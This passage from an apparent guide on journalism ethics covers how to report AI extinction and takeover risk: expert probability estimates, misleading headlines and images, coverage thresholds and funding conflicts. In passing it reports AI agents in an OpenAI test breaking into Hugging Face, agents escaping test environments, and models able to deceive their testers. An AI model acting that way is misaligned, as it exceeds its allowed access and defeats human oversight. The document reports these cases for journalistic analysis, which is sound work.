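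The IPCC's vocabulary wouldn't solve the problem. On its scale, a 9 percent chance that everyone dies is "very unlikely," which most readers would find reassuring. The phrase is accurate about the probability but leaves out how bad the event would be. "Risk" is ambiguous, since it can refer to the probability, the severity or both.

### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He called this his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely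 that many people would die, but he was not predicting extinction.

Christiano's opening sentence gives an event and a deadline, but "high" could mean very different probabilities. A nuclear engineer would call 1 in 1,000 high, while a gambler might not use the word below 60 percent. Christiano said it was hard to put a figure on the risk, but estimated that if AI development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip." He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow development down. A reporter who quotes only the opening sentence omits his estimate and leaves readers to guess what he meant by "high."

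A week later Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and significantly more than 10 percent if companies go full speed ahead (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This doesn't mean he had become much less worried, because the new figure covers one year and the earlier coin flip covered three. If the risk is constant, a 50 percent chance over three years is about 21 percent a year. That fits his estimate for the full-speed case, especially as he expects much of the risk to come later.

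The headline on Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes the podcast remark sound more exact than it was. "More like 10 than 1" gives only the rough size of the risk, and someone who thought it was 6 percent could have said it. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) is better because it keeps both the deadline and the condition. The worst version is Wells's subheading, that a top researcher said AI "will probably kill most of us." Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half.

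### Whether to print the number

One reason to leave these figures out is false precision. "Ten percent" sounds measured, but Axios explains that inside an AI company it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Another reason is that nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain, but we can't do this for extinction. Forecasts of AI progress do have a record, and it isn't encouraging. According to Grey and Segerie, professional forecasters in 2021 expected the best AI to score 12.7 percent on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but it scored 50.3 percent.

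People's estimates also tend to drift towards a number they have just heard, an effect called anchoring. The lightning experiment that Grace and colleagues cited suggests how large this effect can be. Experts hear numbers too, and Hinton openly adjusted his estimate towards his colleagues' views, so 10 to 20 percent may be a popular estimate partly because other experts already give it.

The best argument for printing the numbers is that words can hide disagreement. LeCun's figure is below 0.01 percent and Hubinger's is above 10 percent, a gap of more than a thousandfold, yet both men could agree that AI "carries some risk." Reporters can also question numbers. They can compare Christiano's with each other, as above, and partly check his prediction of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. They can't do either with "meaningful risk," the phrase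 he used in September.

On balance, the number belongs in the story when the source can say what event it refers to and by when. Otherwise, the source's reasons deserve more space than the figure. A good suggestion from Yudkowsky and Soares's website is to ask for several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. If a source says 40 percent if companies carry on and 5 percent if governments slow them down, readers can see that the source thinks the outcome depends on what people do, which a single figure of 20 percent would hide.

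### The aircraft comparison

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) asked readers whether they would board a plane with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 chance of disaster. In September 2026, Axios used a different version of the analogy, in which Boeing's head of safety says the next generation of aircraft has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe and admits that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

The comparison with flying is right about tolerable risk. Few people would accept a 10 percent chance of dying unless they had to, even if they first think of the 90 percent chance of surviving. A much smaller risk would also be unacceptable. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if 1 in 10,000 crashed, which is LeCun's upper limit for the risk from AI, there would be about ten crashes a day and few people would fly. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because passengers can choose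 not to fly, while people who never use AI would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe.

But the plane comparison obscures where the number comes from. If an engineer said that a plane had a 10 percent chance of crashing, we would assume the number came from tests, failed parts or earlier crashes. Hubinger's figure has reasons behind it but no such record, and other experts look at the same evidence and reach a figure near zero. The comparison also works only if people lose very little by refusing to board. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, or fears that a rival country will build it anyway, wouldn't accept that.

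Defenders of the comparison can reply that in aviation, missing evidence counts against the manufacturer, since regulators ground an aircraft until its maker shows that it is safe. This is a strong point about who should bear the burden of proof, but it adds no evidence for the 10 percent figure. A writer who uses the comparison should say whether it is meant to support the figure or a view about the burden of proof.

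### A bad estimate rewritten

The 2025 column from Axios introduced its plane analogy with the claim that "the very makers of AI" put the chance of human extinction at 1 in 10, or perhaps 1 in 5. It had figures from only two heads of AI companies. Elon Musk had put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20 percent, and Amodei's p(doom) was 10 to 25 percent, so the top of the range should have been 1 in 4. A third figure, about 10 percent, came from the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called the underlying risk "pretty high" without giving a number, and also said he was optimistic. The column gave no time frame for these estimates, and treated destroying the world, p(doom) and extinction as the same thing.

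Here is a fairer version, with a gap where the reporter still has to make some calls:

> Three heads of AI companies have put very different numbers on the danger. Elon Musk has said the chance that AI destroys the world could be as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun of AMI Labs put it below 0.01 percent in 2024. These are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and there is no agreed way to calculate them. We asked all three what outcome they had in mind, by what date, and how they had arrived at their figure. [Add their answers, or say who did not reply.]

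## Headlines, pictures and comparisons

Only 40 percent of news readers go beyond the headline, according to *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to spot clickbait. The rest never see a probability reported in the article, however carefully it is worded. Reporters often have little say over the headline and picture that these readers do see. A sub-editor normally writes the headline, as Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) note in *Claims of causality in health news*, and someone else may choose the picture.

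Experiments show that a misleading headline affects even people who read the whole article. They also suggest that a story can have an accurate headline without losing readers.

### What readers take from a headline

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that were true but stressed a minor point. One story reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more in the long term. Some students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and others saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up." Among the 51 students who took part, those who saw misleading headlines scored 46 percent on a quiz about the stories and the rest scored 58 percent, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*.

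With opinion pieces, by contrast, the headline affected what people concluded but not what they remembered. *How headlines sometimes matter* (Lumley, 2014) quotes a *New Yorker* summary reporting that, after a misleading headline about genetically modified food, people predicted far higher public health costs than the evidence justified. With the factual stories, they noticed the mismatch with the headline and allowed for it. Extinction stories consist largely of forecasts and arguments, so they are probably closer to the opinion pieces. A reader may remember accurately what each expert said and still accept the headline's conclusion.

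*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports two larger experiments on whether reading an article corrects misunderstandings caused by its headline. In the first, 629 Americans saw an accurate headline, an exaggerated one ("White wine has a scary link to skin cancer") or a question, either alone or with the full article. Among people who saw the exaggerated headline, those who also read the article did no better on factual questions than those who saw only the headline. The second experiment, with 1,674 people and three other news stories, found a smaller effect. Among those who read the full article, an exaggerated headline lowered the score by 0.19 points out of 3 and a question lowered it by 0.26. Neither experiment found that headlines changed how much at risk people felt.

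Question headlines are common in this field. CBS News called its September poll report *Will AI harm humans?*, and 董's headline asks whether AI will really destroy humanity. These results suggest that a question headline leaves readers worse informed than a plain statement would, though an editor may think it the cautious choice when experts disagree. *Most Americans worry AI will act on its own to harm people* gives the main finding of the CBS poll in about the same space as a short question and its subheading.

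*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports five experiments in which Chinese participants read health headlines, some starting with words such as "Shocking!" At first, people believed those headlines less than the plain versions. When they saw the claims again two weeks or more later, their doubts had faded and their belief had risen, even among people who had read an article. The claims were true, so the experiments don't show that people came to believe anything false. But an editor can't count on readers to keep doubting a claim because its headline looked like clickbait.

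### Whether accuracy costs readers

Alarming stories attract attention. Freethink quotes a *Guardian* writer who said in 2023 that his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Because the two pieces covered different subjects, the comparison doesn't show what the wording adds, which is what an editor who has already chosen the subject needs to know.

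Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, tested repairs to misleading headlines with 399 people. Some saw the misleading headlines, and others saw versions that added missing context, marked uncertainty or removed emotional words, such as "Bloody secret revealed" in a headline about lab-grown meat. Removing emotional words made the headlines more credible and easier to interpret correctly. Rony had predicted that it would put readers off, but it didn't. The participants were online workers, nearly four-fifths of them men, and the headlines avoided politics, so the result might not hold for stories about AI extinction risk.

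News organisations don't seem to avoid cautious material either. Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 health press releases, suggesting to some press offices that they match the wording of claims to the evidence. About 55 percent of releases got news coverage with or without these suggestions. When the final release matched its claims to the evidence, 60 percent of news headlines did too, compared with 32 percent when it did not. That comparison wasn't randomised, and the gap in the randomised one was only four points, partly because many press offices had become more cautious on their own. Given the possible link, reporters could file a suggested headline with the story as a simple precaution.

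*Reading dies in complexity* describes thousands of tests at the *Washington Post* and the website *Upworthy*, which found that readers were more likely to click on simple headlines than complex ones. Journalists showed no such preference, so they may be poor judges of what readers find simple. Readers' preference puts pressure on editors to drop qualifications, but a qualification such as "within ten years" can be simple too.

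### The anxiety index

Researchers have also tried to measure how unsettling AI headlines are. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024), a University of Málaga study, covers 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The headlines were published between June 2022 and May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's release.

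Software recorded features such as whether AI was the subject of the verb, whether the verb normally describes people, and whether the headline referred to the future. GPT-4o checked the headlines for four fears, including AI escaping human control. Sanguinetti and Palomo kept nine features and combined them into a score from 0 to 10 using principal component analysis, a method that condenses overlapping measures into fewer numbers.

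The number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409 after ChatGPT's release, and their average anxiety score rose by 10.6 percent. The score fell by 6.8 percent in the national papers and rose by 61.4 percent in the regional ones.

The study's growth rates imply that the regional average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style, because *La Voz de Galicia*, the least anxious of the ten papers, came to publish a smaller share of the region's AI headlines. By those rates, its 79 AI headlines before ChatGPT were more than three-quarters of the regional total, and its share then fell to about a third. Scores at four of the five regional papers rose by between 16 and 59 percent, all less than the combined figure.

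The name of the index also overstates what it measures, because nobody asked readers how they felt. A headline scores higher if it is easier to read or uses more pronouns. The index also counts any headline in which AI does something as a sign of anxiety, so *AI agents broke into Hugging Face* would raise the score even though it accurately describes what happened in July 2026. The study is better evidence that headline style changed in 2023 than that newspapers were frightening people. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones throughout, which is consistent with the studies of whole articles.

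### Faults that exaggerate

Dropping "could" changes a headline more than an editor may realise. Fredera (2017) describes research in which readers treated "may," "might" and "could" as interchangeable and much weaker than a flat statement of cause. The research concerned health claims, but the subheading that had Paul Christiano saying AI "will probably kill most of us" shows the same problem. It also left out his timeframe and his condition. A corrected version is *Christiano sees even odds of AI takeover within three years if development doesn't slow*. Keeping "could" is only a minimum, because the word doesn't indicate how likely the event is.

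Freethink quotes a 2023 headline that is misleading even with the word "could": "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" The usual argument for extinction risk does not depend on evil AI or robots. *Superhuman AI could cause human extinction, researcher warns* would keep the claim without the film imagery, and naming the researcher would improve it further.

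Illustrating an AI story with a robot makes the same mistake. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a CNN article that used a picture of a humanoid robot, though its subject was investors who use software to find patterns in financial data. In a story about extinction, such a picture also suggests that the danger would come from robot soldiers. Better Images of AI, a project that supplies alternatives, has a photograph of three computer chips, which GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, printed with a caption explaining what the chips do. Other pictures in the collection are less clear. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* includes one that shows two playing cards with the letters A and I over human mouths. It avoids robots, but a newspaper reader would learn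 very little from it.

A portrait of the speaker is usually a safe choice, but an editor should avoid putting one researcher's face under a headline about another's prediction. In a second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved. They rated photographs of victims and other innocent people more negatively when the headline was about the culprit.

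Words for feelings and intentions are harder to police. In 2023 a *New York Times* reporter published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known as the "Sydney tried to break up my marriage" story. "Tried" implies a purpose. The headline *Microsoft chatbot's messages told reporter to leave his wife* describes what appeared on the screen, and it is still strange. Similarly, a researcher who says that a model can deceive its testers is making a claim about capability. A headline saying that the model "hates being watched" would add an emotion that nobody had observed.

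The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, tells journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics and not to use gendered pronouns for it, according to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. Freethink's advice goes further and rules out "behaves" as well as "wants." Ruling out "behaves" seems excessive, because engineers talk about the behaviour of bridges without implying that bridges have minds. Reporters need some verb for what an agent did, and a vague word like "malfunctioned" could hide that it carried out a long series of steps.

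Headlines have used "godfather" both for Hinton, explaining how humanity could end, and for LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about extinction. The word is a poor choice in both cases because it lends each man authority without giving readers a reason to prefer either view. "Computer scientist" fits both men and is only slightly longer.

### Comparisons

A comparison can imply a conclusion without arguing for it. Sanguinetti and Palomo quote the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence." People encounter things that already exist, so the verb leaves out the companies that built the AI. A reporter can quote the phrase and name those companies in the next sentence.

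In Kennedy's headline, Hinton warns of an AI "Chernobyl." Humanity survived Chernobyl, so the comparison suggests a catastrophe rather than extinction. The headline would be clearer if it named the kind of accident Hinton had in mind.

Reassuring comparisons need the same treatment. In their checklist, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against uncritically likening AI to electricity or the industrial revolution, which they call "a great marketing tactic." In 2025 they put AI in the same class as electricity themselves, which is consistent with their warning because they defended the comparison in a long essay. A headline such as *AI is just like electricity* would leave out that defence and the main point in dispute, which is whether AI could come to act against people's wishes in a way that electricity can't.

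### Faults that dismiss

Editors who distrust alarm can make the opposite mistakes. Weiss-Blatt's Freethink essay complains about sensational coverage but calls the people giving warnings "doomers" and the public reaction "mass hysteria." The label "doomer" covers both Hinton and Soares, though Soares is far more pessimistic. Giving each person's estimate takes a few more words but shows readers how much the two differ.

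Sceptics get labels too, such as "AI Risk Deniers" in Futrelle's headline. The phrase evokes climate denial, but experts are much more divided about AI risk than about climate change. The technology journalist Casey Newton sorted the whole debate into people who think AI "is fake and sucks" and people who think it is "real and dangerous." In the blog post *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, Stiefel objects that many of the critics Newton attacked believe both.

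The headline on LeCun's press event in Seoul said that he called AI domination of humanity science fiction. The quotation is fair, but it gives his conclusion without his reason. *LeCun: AI will improve too gradually to take over* is just as short and gives his argument, so readers can ask whether it is true. Calling something science fiction doesn't show that it won't happen, because many things in old science fiction have since been built.

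"Hype" is worse because it can mean either that a product doesn't work as advertised or that a warning is exaggerated. A reporter who writes "AI doom hype" should say which claim is exaggerated and give the evidence against it. If there isn't room for that, "warning" or "forecast" is a better word.

Personal details can also replace an argument. Gioino's headline says Soares hasn't added to his retirement account in a decade. This suggests he is sincere but not that he is right, and some readers will laugh at him. It would be fairer to put his forecast in the headline and his savings in the story. A speaker's age, accent or nervous manner seldom belongs in either. A reporter who suspects that an elderly scientist is out of touch can ask about recent systems and print the answer.

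### The 2022 checklist and systems that act

Kapoor and Narayanan based their list on an analysis of more than 50 stories from five publications, including the *New York Times* and CNN, according to their blog, AI Snake Oil. A slide reproduced in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* shows the most frequent faults, including attributing agency to AI, suggestive pictures and hyperbole. They published the list two months before ChatGPT came out, and some items hold up better today than others.

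| Pitfall in 2022 | How well it fits in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Describing AI as acting without human supervision | Outdated as a general rule now that AI agents are in use. Reporters should still name whoever set the task. |
| Robot pictures for stories about software | Fits fully. |
| Comparing AI's skills with people's | Partly fits. The objection that AI works only in narrow settings is much weaker, but readers still need to know which task the comparison covered. |
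| Claims about future progress without evidence | Fits as a demand for reasons, not as a presumption that the claim is false. |
| Putting limitations at the end of the story | Fits, and applies equally to the best counterargument in an extinction story. |
| Presenting critics merely as "skeptics" | Fits, and applies equally to "doomers." |
| Calling AI an inscrutable black box | Fits where the phrase excuses the developer. |

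The item on future progress is a useful warning to sceptical editors that a poorly supported prediction can still come true. Its example was a *New York Times* prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational." The newspaper may have given too little evidence for this, but millions of people were soon having conversations with ChatGPT.

AP has since added an entry for "AI agent" to its May 2026 stylebook, defining it as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain what the agent is for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). The definition is useful for headlines because it covers who the agent acts for. *AI agents hack Hugging Face* is accurate but leaves out who was running them, while *OpenAI hacks Hugging Face* suggests that the company ordered the attack. *AI agents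 in OpenAI test hack Hugging Face* avoids both problems in eight words.

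## The ethics of reporting a speculative catastrophe

Even with well-chosen sources, a properly explained probability and an accurate headline, an editor must still decide how prominently to run a story about AI extinction. Nobody can check the central claim in advance, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to correct the coverage. Publishing may frighten people over something that never happens, but holding back may keep them from learning about a danger that other people are creating.

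A sensible rule is to give a claim about a speculative catastrophe prominent coverage if someone has explained how the catastrophe would happen, some observable evidence supports part of the explanation, and qualified people still hold the view after hearing the best objections. The claim that AI could cause human extinction meets these conditions, but the claim that it will do so by 2030 does not, though reporters can still cover it as a minority forecast.

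### The code and its 2026 revision

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, adopted its first code of ethics in 1926. The code's four principles are to seek truth and report it, minimize harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. It is voluntary, and SPJ can't enforce it.

In 2026 the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) revised its Code of Ethics for the first time in 12 years, keeping its four principles. The board endorsed the changes on 25 September and 93 percent of voting members approved them in early October, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that the August draft added that journalists "are ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools and technology used." That line concerns journalists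 who use AI, but the drafters avoided the term "AI" so that the text wouldn't date.

The code may not reach many of the people who now shape the debate. About a third of American journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to a Pew study cited in The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). Liz Kelly Nelson, who runs an organisation for independent journalists, told CJR that she wasn't sure how relevant the code still was. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* found that there is no shared standard for covering AI either, so reporters have to work out how the general principles apply.

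The previous version of the Society of Professional Journalists' code (SPJ, 2014) told journalists to verify information before releasing it. A reporter can't verify a forecast of extinction, but can verify what the speaker said, what evidence they rely on and whether that evidence exists. Checking only the quote isn't enough, because readers want to know whether to believe the forecast.

SPJ asked journalists to balance the public's need for information against "potential harm or discomfort." Discomfort alone therefore does not justify dropping a story, but it does justify leaving out an imagined description of how everyone would die and taking more care in a programme for children.

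Independence means resisting pressure from donors and advertisers, and the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) also asked journalists to examine how their own values shape their reporting. A newsroom covering AI risk may have financial ties to AI companies, and a reporter may be privately terrified of extinction or contemptuous of the idea. Accountability is the hardest principle to apply, because a newspaper can't promptly correct a forecast about 2036.

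These duties conflict when a well-placed source says something frightening and gives no details. Waiting for evidence serves accuracy, but readers may need to know now that an insider is alarmed. One option is to publish quickly but report only the warning, the source's role and the missing evidence, and to save the larger story until someone has checked the claim.

### Arguments for prominent coverage

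People who want more coverage usually start with the stakes. Even at a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, the expected number of deaths is:

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

At 10 percent, it is 800 million. Newspapers give a great deal of space to dangers that kill far fewer people.

But this argument works for any disaster anyone can imagine. If a man in a park says that a comet cult has a one in a million chance of ending the world, the same multiplication gives 8,000 expected deaths. An editor can't lead with that claim, or with another man's claim that the chance is one in a thousand. Large stakes justify attention only when there is some reason, apart from the multiplication, to take the probability seriously.

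The argument from the right to know is better. Nobody asked the public to consent to this risk, so people have a strong claim to know that some of the researchers building the technology think it could kill everyone. They have that claim even if the researchers are wrong, because voters and investors can use the fact that people inside powerful companies believe this. But the public's right to know doesn't entitle anyone to have their forecast presented as likely.

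Supporters of coverage also argue that ignoring the subject isn't neutral, because silence favours the AI companies taking the risk, which can carry on as before. They are right, but coverage can also favour particular interests, such as a company that wants rules written to suit itself or a campaign group that needs donations. Editors can't avoid responsibility by publishing nothing, but this doesn't settle how much they should publish.

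### A threshold for coverage

An editor needs a test that separates serious warnings from unfounded ones. The one proposed above has three parts.

- *A stated mechanism.* The source can describe the steps from now to the catastrophe in enough detail for somebody to dispute one of them.
- *Observable evidence.* Something that has already happened supports at least one step.
- *Support after scrutiny.* People with relevant knowledge still hold the view after hearing the best case against it.

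Two old scares show how it works.

| Claim | Mechanism | Evidence | Support after scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world will end in 2012, when the Maya calendar does | None | None | None |
| A particle collider will make a black hole that swallows the Earth (2008) | Yes | None, and cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions harmlessly | Almost none among physicists |
| AI could cause human extinction | Yes | Some for the early steps, such as agents escaping their test environments, but none for the last | Yes, though other qualified people reject it |
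| AI will kill everyone by 2030 | Yes, but it must also explain the date | Very little about the date | Little |

The stakes were the same in all four cases, so they can't distinguish one case from another. The collider scare deserved coverage as a question physicists had answered rather than as an unresolved danger.

The first part of the test requires a mechanism that qualified people can argue about, and AI extinction meets it because they do argue about how it could happen. Michael Jordan would disagree, since he finds no step in the reasoning towards superintelligence credible. But if the test required a mechanism that everyone accepted, newspapers could never report a scientific dispute.

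A more serious objection is that the threshold would shut out early warnings. When Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, he had a proposed mechanism and some qualified supporters but hardly any observable evidence. Under this rule, his argument belonged in book reviews and science features, not on the front page. If he turns out to be right, the rule would have delayed public thinking about the problem by years. That would be a real loss, but the threshold is probably still justified, because an editor in 2014 had no good way of telling Bostrom's argument from other clever ones that would come to nothing.

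The threshold also addresses part of the complaint that publicity serves the speaker. Almost every news story serves somebody, and a warning that meets the threshold is worth covering whoever gives it. But it doesn't deserve a new story every time a famous person repeats it. Reporters should look for something new, such as an incident, a study, a change of mind or a decision that somebody has to make, because a story that only repeats the claim probably benefits the speaker most.

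Promises, such as an end to all disease within ten years, should have to pass the same test.

### Fear, fatalism and advice

Two days after the resignation that set off the September coverage, Emily Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, made the common complaint that the researcher's warning didn't tell people what to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a message from a friend, an arts reporter, who asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse." Forlini had no answer. The warning named no project to shut down, proposed no law and came with no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, called it "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy."

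Forlini criticizes the warning for lacking both evidence and advice, and the two complaints call for different responses. The lack of evidence bears on whether the warning is true. A warning without advice can still be true, just as a diagnosis can be right when the doctor has no cure, but the lack of advice matters because of what fear without it may do to people. Forlini still saw value in the warning, partly because it might encourage other researchers to speak, and she wanted reporters to press for more specific claims.

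Research on health and safety warnings partly supports her. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by about 0.29 of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired, which counts against the idea that fear generally paralyses people.

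That research fits AI only loosely. Health warnings usually recommend something a person can do alone, such as giving up smoking, but there is no equivalent for superintelligence. The studies also measured persuasion, so they can't show how much distress the messages caused. For AI, the evidence of distress is mostly anecdotes like Forlini's. In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, which might reflect fatalism or just a weakly held belief.

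Some simple reporting choices can reduce needless fear. An article summarised in SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) lists ways AI might end humanity, including a bioweapon, a drone war and a nuclear bomb. Such a list makes the danger vivid without explaining why an AI would do any of these things or what obstacles it would face. The article also points out that AI is far from the only threat to the species, which helps readers keep the risk in proportion.

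Reporters don't have to wait for the person giving the warning to supply the advice. They can find out who will make the next decision, when, and what people on different sides want from it. An invented example:

> The Senate committee will vote on the bill on 3 March. It would let regulators delay the release of an AI model that fails a safety test. Supporters say companies can't be trusted to judge their own models. Opponents say nobody has a reliable test. The committee is taking public comments until 20 February.

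This gives a worried reader something to do without telling them which side to take. It would be dishonest to suggest, without evidence, that a reader can lower the risk by closing a chatbot account. A truthful answer to Forlini's friend might be that one person can do very little, that governments and a few companies can do a great deal, and that experts disagree about what those institutions should do.

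### When a conclusion becomes advocacy

SPJ told journalists to "label advocacy and commentary," which leaves open where reporting ends. Reporters can state a conclusion in their own voice if the evidence they show would convince a fair reader whatever that reader wanted to happen. Here are four sentences a reporter might want to write, in order of how much they add to the evidence:

1. "The agents broke into Hugging Face." There are records of this, so the reporter can state it.
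2. "The survey doesn't show that most AI researchers expect extinction." This is an inference, but anyone can check it against the figures.
3. "The company was reckless." This combines facts about precautions with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A reporter should give the facts and attribute the judgment.
4. "Governments must stop the development of superintelligence." This is advocacy, and belongs in a labelled opinion piece even if it is correct.

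A newsroom can also campaign through its choice of stories, even if every sentence it publishes is accurate. If it covers every escaped agent but no successful safety test, or every failed prediction of doom but no escaped agent, readers will get a slanted picture that can't be traced to any single article.

Some outlets deal with this by stating their outlook openly. *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), the policy of the AI newsletter Transformer, says that AI may soon reshape society and could pose large risks, but doesn't claim to know how likely this is. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, is more skeptical of such warnings. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (September 2026), it introduced nine new fellows, each eligible for up to $25,000, and complained that Big Tech was "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Each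 fellow must also carry out an "impact plan" to get the findings to people who can use them. Sending a finished investigation to a regulator is harmless, but the plan becomes advocacy if the hoped-for impact determines what the investigation finds.

It is better for an outlet to announce its outlook than to hide it. But few readers who follow a link to an article will look up the policy page, so an outlet that has announced its outlook has extra reason to include the best opposing argument in the article itself.

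Reporters also disagree about how far to trust the sincerity of AI executives. One writer told The Objective that founders generally believe their own predictions and that coverage should reflect this. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry who also works in public relations, replied that the companies have an incentive to mislead, and that he is most sceptical of what he wants to be true. The two positions are compatible, because an executive can be sincere and still be mistaken. Zitron's scepticism towards his own hopes would be equally useful to reporters who want to expose a fraud and those who want to prevent a catastrophe.

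### Journalists' own funders

Reporters who ask experts about their funding should expect to be asked about their own. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, trains journalists and places them in newsrooms for nine months. According to the center's *Fellowship*, its partner newsrooms include NPR, CBS News and *Fortune*, and salaries for the next ordinary fellowships range from $75,000 to $120,000. The center has received about $26 million since 2022, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving manages the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and funds many groups concerned about AI risk.

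Funding for AI journalism is growing. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would spend that sum by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and that NPR would get another $250,000 separately.

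In 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) found that OpenAI complained about the funding rather than the reporting, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1 percent of what Tarbell has received, so it is hard to believe that the donation bought the story. NBC should still have disclosed the link from the start, because the donor was in the story and the delay gave OpenAI a chance to talk about the funding instead of the threats.

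Tarbell says that it never directs coverage and that host newsrooms have complete autonomy. Tani notes that fellows have written favourable stories about AI and critical ones about OpenAI and Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Both positions have merit, because a firewall can stop a donor from ordering a story but can't stop the donor's money from affecting which subjects have a reporter. Independent judges may also be scarce. Tani asked a leading thinker on media ethics for an opinion, but the person declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

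Critics have tried to show that the funding affects coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows (16, up from seven the year before) and found many about AI safety and regulation. But it gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about those subjects. Several of its examples concern present harms that extinction talk supposedly crowds out, such as deepfakes, eating disorders and the energy use of data centres. A later article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), makes the charge more specific by linking the funders to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, which is worth mentioning when a fellow compares Anthropic with its rivals.

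Past grants are harder to judge. In November 2026 the website ZeroHedge criticised a *New York Times* opinion writer for publishing an article about Anthropic's staff on the day the company priced its shares. Earlier that year the writer had received $50,000 from a residency run by Omidyar Network, which owned Anthropic shares worth more than $55 million at the start of trading. The article didn't mention this, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026). There is no direct evidence that the investor influenced the article, and Omidyar Network says its residents have full editorial autonomy. But a one-sentence disclosure would have been easy to add, and a newsroom could make it a rule to disclose any relevant grant from the past two years.

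### Licensing deals and lawsuits

AI companies also fund journalism. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes vetting donors. He argues that a list of banned donors would raise doubts about whether a newsroom could cover them fairly and would seem to endorse everyone else. That is a good reason to accept money from unpopular sources, but taking it makes disclosure more important.

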